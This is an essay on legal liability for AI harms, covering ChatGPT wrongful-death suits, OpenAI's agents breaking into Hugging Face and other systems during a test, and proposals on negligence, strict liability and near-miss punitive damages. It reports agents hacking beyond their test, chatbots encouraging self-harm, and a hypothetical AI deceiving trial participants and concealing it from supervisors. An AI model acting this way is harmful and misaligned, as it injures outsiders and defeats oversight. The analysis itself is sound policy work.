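Another family's suit shows how claimants can build a case with little inside evidence. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that her parents' lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. Claims like this may help courts set a standard of care, but they also give developers a reason to publish less about their rules.

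### When a user harms someone else

Most of these cases concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, but Suzanne Adams was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the case from Soelberg's estate continue alongside hers, partly because causing a user's suicide and causing a user to kill someone else raise different questions. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

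The Adams estate may face a defence that OpenAI has raised in another case. A woman is suing the company over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

American law seldom makes one person responsible for another's deliberate crime. One exception is California's rule, in place since 1976, that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. A company whose systems process a user's every message is in some ways similar to a therapist, but it has far more users than a therapist has patients, and no human may ever read their messages.

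Whether courts decide that developers have a duty to protect strangers from their users will matter a great deal for catastrophic misuse. If a terrorist used a model to cause the $20 trillion of harm in the worked example, the terrorist could pay almost none of it. If the developer had no such duty, the victims would have nobody else to collect from.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running, with no malicious user involved. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and some service credentials, and left Hugging Face with a potentially costly clean-up, according to Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test, so its losses are a clear case of a negative externality.

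Even finding the right defendant could have been difficult. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack without identifying the model responsible. They learned it was OpenAI's because the company came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

If an OpenAI employee had broken in to improve a score on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. A rule called respondeat superior makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their jobs. An AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, and it owes nobody a duty of care, so it commits no legal wrong for which OpenAI could be liable under this rule.

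Legislators could change this, but Weil points out that employers aren't liable for everything their employees do. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would probably be liable for its agents' actions, because they were pursuing the test score OpenAI had set as their goal. The company would probably not be liable for a model that pursued a goal its developers never intended, which is the kind of accident many AI safety researchers fear most.

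For now, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's own staff were negligent. In July, Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, but he wasn't sure this was unreasonable, because companies learn useful things from testing a less restricted model. The case looks stronger now that OpenAI is known to have continued the tests despite warning signs in May, June and early July. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have stopped, and that stopping would have prevented the attack. It might still struggle to win damages, because American courts are often reluctant to award them in negligence cases for purely financial losses.

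Hacking law offers another route, but the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, then sued OpenAI on 29 September in what appears to be the first case over the attack. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST doesn't claim to be a victim of an autonomous hack and wants a court order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's systems. LASST says it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by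 safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A judge could dismiss it because LASST is the wrong claimant, without deciding who is responsible for the agents.

LASST relies on a new California law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Nelson's parents cite the same law and say that it makes OpenAI liable if its product harmed their son. That reading seems too broad, because the law removes a defence but claimants presumably still have to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else their claim requires. California's hacking statute, for example, requires proof that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

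Governments can act when victims don't, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* describes two earlier government actions. The Federal Trade Commission began an investigation, and Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group had approved.

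Other incidents could also lead to lawsuits. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists a May attack on the software registry RubyGems that independent researchers later tied to OpenAI agents. OpenAI says it is investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information and reportedly tried to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

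### Europe's new product rules

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to make clear that software counts as a product, which had been disputed. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. The rules cover AI systems and other software that companies put on the market after that date, but exclude free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

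Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they get help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption. It owes the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm, which could help people injured by a user of the product.

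Some countries still let a company escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for frontier models. A developer whose model had hidden its misbehaviour from every known test would surely use it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or the loss of data they don't use professionally, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not recover anything.

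The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants, including businesses. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, judges could also have presumed that the fault led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

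### Liability in place of new rules

The Trump administration opposes most new safety rules for AI and says that liability can take their place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He later said that OpenAI's management, not the agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face incident (JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026)). On 9 October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, but it did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

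Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that lawyers worry that federal cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Developers and users both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other. Keith adds that responsibility is also hard to assign when several parties have modified a freely available model, or when no human intended the harm.

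Liability is also harder to use without new rules. The families suing OpenAI could invoke negligence per se because California already had a law about suicide. If lawmakers required particular safeguards for frontier models, victims could use a breach in the same way. Without such a requirement, each court has to work out what a careful developer does.

Bessent also accused AI companies of asking for immunity. FedScoop's account only partly supports this. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, which would not stop an injured person from suing. But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI. In Congress, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would keep generally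 applicable state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), so ordinary negligence claims should survive.

Companies can also protect themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright says one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can't stop someone outside the contract from suing the provider, but they may let the provider make a customer cover the cost. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

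Two newer federal proposals respond more directly to the break-ins. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, and Congress had not passed it by 9 November. The bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so its knowledge would be easy to prove. The two sides would still have to argue about which safeguards were reasonable.

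New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would avoid that argument for chatbots by classifying them as products and making providers liable for any injury to a user, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. National Law Review notes that the bill doesn't make clear whether claimants would still have to prove a defect. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, but neither house has passed it. Because the strict rule covers only injuries to users, it would not have helped Hugging Face and probably would not have helped Suzanne Adams's estate.

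## Could stricter liability make developers pay for catastrophic risk?

Legislators or courts could extend the strict liability in New Jersey's chatbot bill to catastrophes caused by frontier models. In the worked example, strict liability would stop a dangerous release that negligence law would not, but it would also stop releases that benefit society. Neither rule has much effect when the damage is far more than the developer can pay.

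### The two rules in the worked example

Suppose first that the developer could pay any amount and that victims could prove their case. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a developer that took the $3 billion precaution would owe nothing under negligence law and would earn $7 billion from the release. Without the precaution, it would face $20 billion in expected damages and lose $10 billion on average. It would therefore take the precaution and release the model, which is the best outcome for society.

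Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for a catastrophe no matter how careful it had been. As in the first section, the developer would then withhold a release worth $12 billion to society, because it would pay for all the harm but earn nothing from the benefits to other people.

At a risk of 1 in 250, strict liability works better than negligence law. Even a careful release would cost society $18 billion, but the developer would still make its $7 billion under negligence law. Strict liability would stop the release, because the developer would expect to lose $33 billion.

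In this table, a careful release is one with the precaution and a careless release is one without it.

| Risk before the precaution | Best for society | Negligence, unlimited assets | Strict liability, unlimited assets | Negligence, $1 trillion | Strict liability, $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Careful release | Careful release | No release | Careless release | Careless release |
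| 1 in 500 | Careful release | Careful release | No release | Careless release | Careless release |
| 1 in 250 | No release | Careful release | No release | Careful release | Careless release |

The last two columns assume the developer has only $1 trillion to lose. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, skipping the precaution exposes the developer to $1 billion of expected damages. Taking the precaution would save it all of that under negligence and half under strict liability, but either saving is less than the precaution's $3 billion cost.

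Negligence comes closer than strict liability to making the developer buy the precaution, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof companies would predict. The developer would need $3 trillion at stake to buy it under negligence, compared with $6 trillion under strict liability. If the risk were 1 in 250, the precaution would save the developer $4 billion under negligence, so the developer would buy it, but would still release a model that it ought to withhold.

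In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan uses this advantage to argue against strict liability for catastrophes. The paper's example is a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. Spending $10 million on safeguards would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, spending $50 million would cut it to 0.5%, and spending $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. Society would do best if the developer spent $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer would spend only $10 million, because spending another $40 million would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million.

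Under negligence, the developer would buy the $50 million set if a court accepted that as reasonable care, because the cheapest set would cost it $60 million, including expected damages. But if the court required the $200 million set, the developer would do better to buy the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy. So when a company can't pay for the harm it might do, a court may get it to take more precautions by setting a lower standard of care.

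### Can it be negligent to release a model at all?

The table assumes that courts would ask only whether the developer took the precaution, not whether it should have released the model. Weil defended this view of negligence law on AXRP. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether someone driving alone needed such a heavy car.

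Ramakrishnan thinks driving is a poor comparison, because society accepts its ordinary risks. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court said a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could reason the same way about a model with a 1-in-250 risk of catastrophe. A developer with unlimited assets would then make the right decision in all three rows under a negligence rule.

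For a developer with $1 trillion, however, this stricter version of negligence would backfire at 1 in 250. The developer would be liable with or without the precaution, so it would release the model without it.

Ramakrishnan also wants to make negligence easier to prove. Under his proposal, when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it was careful. He would also let victims recover purely financial losses in such cases. These changes would have greatly helped Hugging Face if it had sued OpenAI. A careful developer could still hope to persuade a jury, so it would keep some incentive to take precautions, even against harm it could never pay for.

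### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

The law already imposes strict liability for some activities. If a neighbour's blasting or pet tiger injures you, he has to compensate you even if he took reasonable precautions (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*). Lawyers call such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil wants courts or legislators to extend this category to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals.

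Even under strict liability, the developer could lose at most $1 trillion. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money and a court could still order it to pay.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Punitive damages would divide that $2 billion among the participants, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

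That award is too small unless a case like this was certain to happen. If its chance was 1 in 10, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk that costs others $2 billion. Weil's general formula, in his essay *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this. A plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, are

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

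*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the case is related to the catastrophe. *E*ₚ measures how much the uncompensable risk falls when a developer takes precautions against this plaintiff's injury, and *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ over all compensable injuries.

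If only one kind of smaller case is possible, with probability *q* and harm *C*, then *C*ₜ is *qC* and the last fraction is 1. The formula reduces to

*S* = *N* / *q*,

which is the expected uncompensable harm divided by the probability of a compensable case. Weil also suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm that the system actually did. That would remove the division by *q*, and the developer would again pay too little.

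In the worked example, the expected harm is $20 billion, of which the developer would pay $1 billion, so *N* is $19 billion. If there is a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller case, the award in that case should be $190 billion. If the precaution halves *N*, it also halves the award, which saves the developer an expected $9.5 billion. Together with the $0.5 billion it already saved, this makes the $3 billion precaution worth $10 billion to the developer, which is also its value to society.

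If the chance of a smaller case is 1 in 100, the award should be $1.9 trillion, but the developer has only $1 trillion. With the precaution, the proper award would be $950 billion, only slightly less than the developer would lose without it. The developer would therefore gain only about $1 billion from taking the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if it also prevented smaller cases. If it halved the chance of those too, it would be worth $5.5 billion to the developer.

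The developer can afford the full award only if smaller cases are at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe, because it can pay $1 trillion of the $20 trillion, which leaves uncompensable harm of 19 times its assets. If the developer could in practice raise only a few hundred billion dollars, the ratio would have to be much higher.

### Legal obstacles

Courts would have to change the law considerably to make such awards, because they now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil described that standard on AXRP as "even a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have done it". A developer that followed the usual safety practices would rarely meet it.

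The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In Weil's drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. If the harm in the smaller case of the worked example were $10 million, a $190 billion award would be 19,000 times as large. Courts have no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never happened.

Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes on their own. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago for punitive damages that make up for harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, and the courts didn't follow them. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which Weil thinks might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from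 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund so that a few victims don't receive all of the money.

Strict liability is a smaller legal change, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it would last. Under an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, and many companies may soon release powerful models. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than to those who use them, which would be a serious problem in cases of misuse.

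Juries would then have to estimate *N*. Weil wants them to ask how large a risk a reasonable person would have seen when the developer released the model. He suggests that experts list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one whether the model is capable of it and how likely the model is to do it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler method, in which a fixed formula raises damages for each warning sign on a checklist that was present. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree.

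Weil argues that large jury errors are acceptable as long as juries are right on average. This holds only if the developer can pay the full award. Once an award exceeds what the developer can pay, raising it further costs the developer nothing, so an overestimate can't make up for an underestimate in another case.

### The benefits that developers don't collect

If Weil's plan worked perfectly, the developer in the worked example would withhold its model at a risk of 1 in 1,000, just as it would under strict liability with unlimited assets. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for this reason and thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models, because they are likely to bring large benefits to people who never pay for them.

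Strict liability could also affect which requests a released model refuses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks which doses of a common medicine are safe. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often, even though most people who ask have good reasons. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

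Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward developers for benefits to others. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause is a badly aimed subsidy, since it rewards careless companies as much as careful ones. In his view, this subsidy makes sense only if making developers pay would reduce benefits to others more than it reduced harm to them, and if governments have no better way to reward the benefits.

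The first condition holds when the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, because withholding the careful release loses $15 billion of benefits to others and prevents $10 billion of expected harm. It fails when the risk is 1 in 250, because withholding the release then prevents $40 billion of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't make a developer more willing to answer the question about medicine. The developer would collect the subsidy and still refuse, unless the government paid specifically for that kind of answer. Ramakrishnan seems right about everyday features. But a subsidy could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise withhold because of strict liability, and catastrophic risk often depends on whether the developer releases a model at all.

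### Would developers stop looking for danger?

Liability may also discourage developers from investigating their own models. Victims can use a company's test records to prove what caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can also lead to punitive damages. A company that never investigated has fewer records to hand over. Ramakrishnan points out that lawsuits over toxic substances have created the same problem. Regulators often press makers of other dangerous products to test and disclose, but he considers the oversight of frontier AI much too weak for that.

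Strict liability would remove only part of this problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still persuade juries to award more. Weil's plan would give developers more to lose from testing. If a test showed that the risk was 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000, *N* would double to $38 billion, and the award in a 1-in-10 case would rise from $190 billion to $380 billion.

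Weil's definition of *N* partly addresses this, because it covers information that the developer "reasonably should have had" as well as what it knew. Skipping an obvious test therefore shouldn't reduce the award. The jury would still have to work out what the skipped test would have found. That is feasible for a standard test that other companies run, but much harder for research into a danger that nobody understands yet. Society depends on developers for much of that research.

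Liability also gives developers a reason to investigate, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for cheap ways to prevent it. It may therefore look for dangers but write little down and publish less. OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack doesn't fully support either side. The company came forward voluntarily but, according to California's complaint, later disclosed little under subpoena.

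### Liability as a gap-filler

Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung earlier argued that liability should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They thought it couldn't deal with very large harms, might slow innovation and would develop too slowly. They also worried that it wouldn't deter developers who underestimated the risk.

Weil replied that near-miss damages would deal with the largest harms. A regulator also has to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how the system failed. Safety rules and negligence law both push companies to adopt established practices, but strict liability also rewards a company for finding better ones. A legislature could announce the liability rules in advance, so nobody would have to wait for years of court decisions.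 To guard against overconfident developers, he would require insurance, which brings in an insurer with its own money at risk.

Weil's point about information is convincing for dangers that first cause smaller accidents. If no smaller accidents come first, no jury ever hears a case, and an early estimate is the only one available. Weil accepts this limit, and he also accepts that liability can't reach every indirect effect, such as the pressure on rivals to hurry when a company publishes a model.

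The two professors disagree less about regulation than the titles of their articles suggest. Weil told AXRP that required safety measures could be useful as long as the law expressly said they didn't block lawsuits. Ramakrishnan wants to keep lawsuits as a backstop even under strong regulation, because companies may capture a regulator or know much more than it does. He also wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly, which would reduce the disclosure problem.

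### Making rivals share the bill

Another way to raise the $1 trillion ceiling is to make other developers pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one company causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damage, the other frontier developers should together pay the rest. Friedman modelled this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

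Suppose seven developers each have $1 trillion. A $20 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt all of them and leave $13 trillion unpaid. The precaution would still reduce each company's expected loss by $0.5 billion, or $3.5 billion in total, so together they would gain by buying it. With five developers, the total reduction would be $2.5 billion, and they would not gain by buying it.

The company that creates the risk would still save only $0.5 billion for itself. Its decision would change only if its rivals put pressure on it or helped to pay. Friedman hopes the companies would agree on safety standards, hire outside auditors and share tools for controlling AI systems. They might also set up a mutual insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members that take more precautions.

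Each rival would prefer to let the others do this work. A company that spent $100 million on checking a competitor would bear the whole cost but share the savings with the other six. In the example, the precaution also needs contributions from nearly everyone, because if two companies refused to pay, the other five would save only $2.5 billion. Monitoring would also be difficult, since developers guard the details of their models most carefully from one another.

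Friedman would base each company's share of the bill on how risky the company is. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he suggests estimating this from figures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect a company's size. A large developer that took the $3 billion precaution would owe as much as an equally large one that didn't, so the formula would reward precautions only if it counted them directly.

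The arrangement could also make a company more reckless if it expected its rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has lost everything. He adds that the rivals would at least worry about any remaining temptation and could act on that concern, whereas today the public bears the cost.

Competing companies that discuss when a model is safe to release could also agree to delay products, keep prices high or set standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption, however, would make collusion easier to hide.

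If all developers shared the cost of damages, each would also have a reason to want the responsible company to win in court. The people best able to explain what that company did wrong often work for its rivals, which would owe money if the victims won. Friedman acknowledges that his plan depends on courts finding developers liable.

### What would settle the argument

Weil's plan needs small accidents that come from the same dangers as catastrophes but happen much more often. The 2026 incidents are encouraging for him, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems without doing catastrophic damage. Supporters would still have to show that such break-ins reveal a danger that could kill millions. It is less clear that smaller cases would come before a terrorist used a model to start a pandemic.

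The victims also have to sue and win. Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue, so OpenAI would have paid nothing for that attack even under a perfect formula. If only one in ten such incidents led to an award, the developer in the worked example could pay in full only if incidents were at least 190 times as likely as the catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan would need evidence that developers test less, or hide more, when they face greater liability. If one state adopted strict liability for frontier models, researchers could compare what developers tested and published before and after. To defend negligence on the ground that AI benefits people other than its developers, he would also have to show that courts can identify the precautions that matter, because a developer that a court finds careful enough pays nothing for the risk that remains.

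For Friedman, the test is whether rivals can detect a skipped precaution and make the company change its plans before the release. Developers could start testing this without a new law by letting a shared auditor inspect their models and publishing how often its objections delayed a release.

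## Has liability made other dangerous industries safer?

No country has yet held frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so nobody can observe how they would respond. But economists have studied how liability affected pollution, workplace accidents and medicine. Their results are fairly encouraging about accidents that happen often and that the company can pay for, though they provide much less evidence about catastrophes.

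### What plants did when their parents gained protection

Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies predicts that a company will take less care when it has less to lose. The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in United States v. Bestfoods let economists test this prediction on toxic waste. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can make polluters clean up contaminated land, at an average cost of $43 million for each site on its priority list. Before the decision, when a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in about half the country made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, if it merely could have controlled it. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent normally owes nothing unless it ran the polluting plant itself.

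*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in those regions with plants in places where parents already had this protection, and found that the ruling increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. According to the 2020 version (Akey and Appel, 2020), this figure covers pollution released into the ground over the following five years, and the main comparison is between plants with the same parent and between plants using the same chemicals. Emissions rose by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents.

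Several details suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more. The increase came from subsidiaries with poor credit, whose parents were the most likely to have faced a bill before the ruling. Changes to production that reduce waste, such as modifying equipment, became at least 15% less common, while output and employment barely changed, so the plants took less care without doing more of the risky activity. Emissions also rose mainly at companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. Akey and Appel warn, however, that the companies in these smaller comparisons also differed in other ways.

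The size of the effect is uncertain. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. This common fix can distort results when there are many zeros. Other economists reran the simplest version of the comparison with a Poisson model, which can handle zeros directly. The estimate changed from a rise of about 5% to a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points either way. This test is too imprecise to distinguish a 9% rise from no change, so it weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it.

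A later ruling, the 2008 Apex Oil decision, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that bond prices then fell, loans became more expensive, and pollution declined at companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals concerned. Lenders with money at risk had a reason to press for cleaner plants. The companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic with computing power might also press for caution if the law put victims ahead of them in a bankruptcy.

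### Moving the danger to a company that can't pay

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold the company raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and the fumes sometimes stopped traffic outside. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because the company was worth only $32, as Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

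Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether companies did this more widely. They studied diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard, because the delay gives a company many ways to avoid paying. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made such diseases more expensive for employers. They link those changes to a substantial change in how fast small companies entered risky industries. This fits the theory, but small companies enter industries for many reasons, so the change could have had other causes.

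The strategy can also backfire. *Liability and organizational choice* points out that a nearly insolvent contractor may take so little care that it creates more liability than the arrangement avoids. If the customer still has to pay part of the damages, the customer may do better to keep the work in-house.

AI companies have similar options. SpaceX already keeps its AI business in a separate subsidiary, and a developer could hire a thinly funded contractor to run its most dangerous tests. Handing over the model itself would be harder, because it is both the source of the danger and the developer's most valuable asset.

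### Strict liability and chemical spills

Comparing American states gives a rougher test of strict liability against negligence. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic sites that the federal program didn't cover, and by 1995 the number had risen to 40. The others relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state over those nine years.

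In an initial comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states. After Alberini and Austin controlled for lasting differences between states, strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries.

But states with a history of bad spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore used each state's past spills, industries, politics and education levels to predict whether it would have strict liability, then compared states using that prediction instead of the actual law. Strict liability now appeared to halve injuries, although changes over time that affected all the states offset part of this. Among states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 10% for every five years the law had been in force.

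This result calls for some caution because it reverses when the method changes. The correction works only if past spills affect current injuries solely by changing the law. That is doubtful, because a plant that leaked last year may well leak again. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), still concludes that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe.

Both versions find that small companies responded differently. In the 1999 figures, a 1% increase in the number of small factories was associated with 1.24% more injuries in strict-liability states, where the number of large factories made no clear difference. In negligence states, more injuries were associated with large factories instead. Large companies may have passed their riskiest work to small ones, as Allied did. But the published version adds that the number of small companies had not necessarily grown,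 so some may instead have been less careful because they had less to lose.

### Workplaces, tankers and hospitals

Accidents at work are usually easier to trace than pollution, because the employer knows who was hurt and where. Under American workers' compensation laws, employers pay fixed benefits to injured workers whether or not anyone was careless, and the workers generally give up the right to sue. Insurers charge each large employer according to its accident record, so the owner of a dangerous factory soon pays higher premiums.

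In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), Moore and Viscusi used differences in workers' compensation benefits between states to estimate the effect on safety. They concluded that considerably more workers would die on the job without workers' compensation. Deaths are a better measure than minor injuries because generous benefits also encourage workers to report injuries they might otherwise ignore.

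The effect of liability is harder to separate from that of regulation for oil spills. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The law makes shipowners strictly liable for cleanup and damages up to a limit, and removes the limit if they were grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. Owners must also prove that they can pay, so they gain less by putting each tanker in a separate company with few other assets. Tankers have spilled far less oil in American waters since then. But the same law required double hulls, and tanker spills had been falling worldwide since the 1970s, so liability can't account for the whole decline.

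Medical malpractice law has the weakest record. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that limited malpractice liability, hospitals spent 5% to 9% less on these patients, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The extra liability in other states had apparently led to more treatment without making patients much safer. Research on other kinds of care has produced mixed results.

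One likely reason is that very sick patients often do badly even when their doctors make no mistakes, so courts have trouble identifying negligence. Most patients injured by negligence never make a claim. Malpractice insurers also tend to base premiums more on a doctor's specialty and location than on past mistakes, so a careless surgeon may pay little more than a careful one.

### When lawsuits drive out useful products

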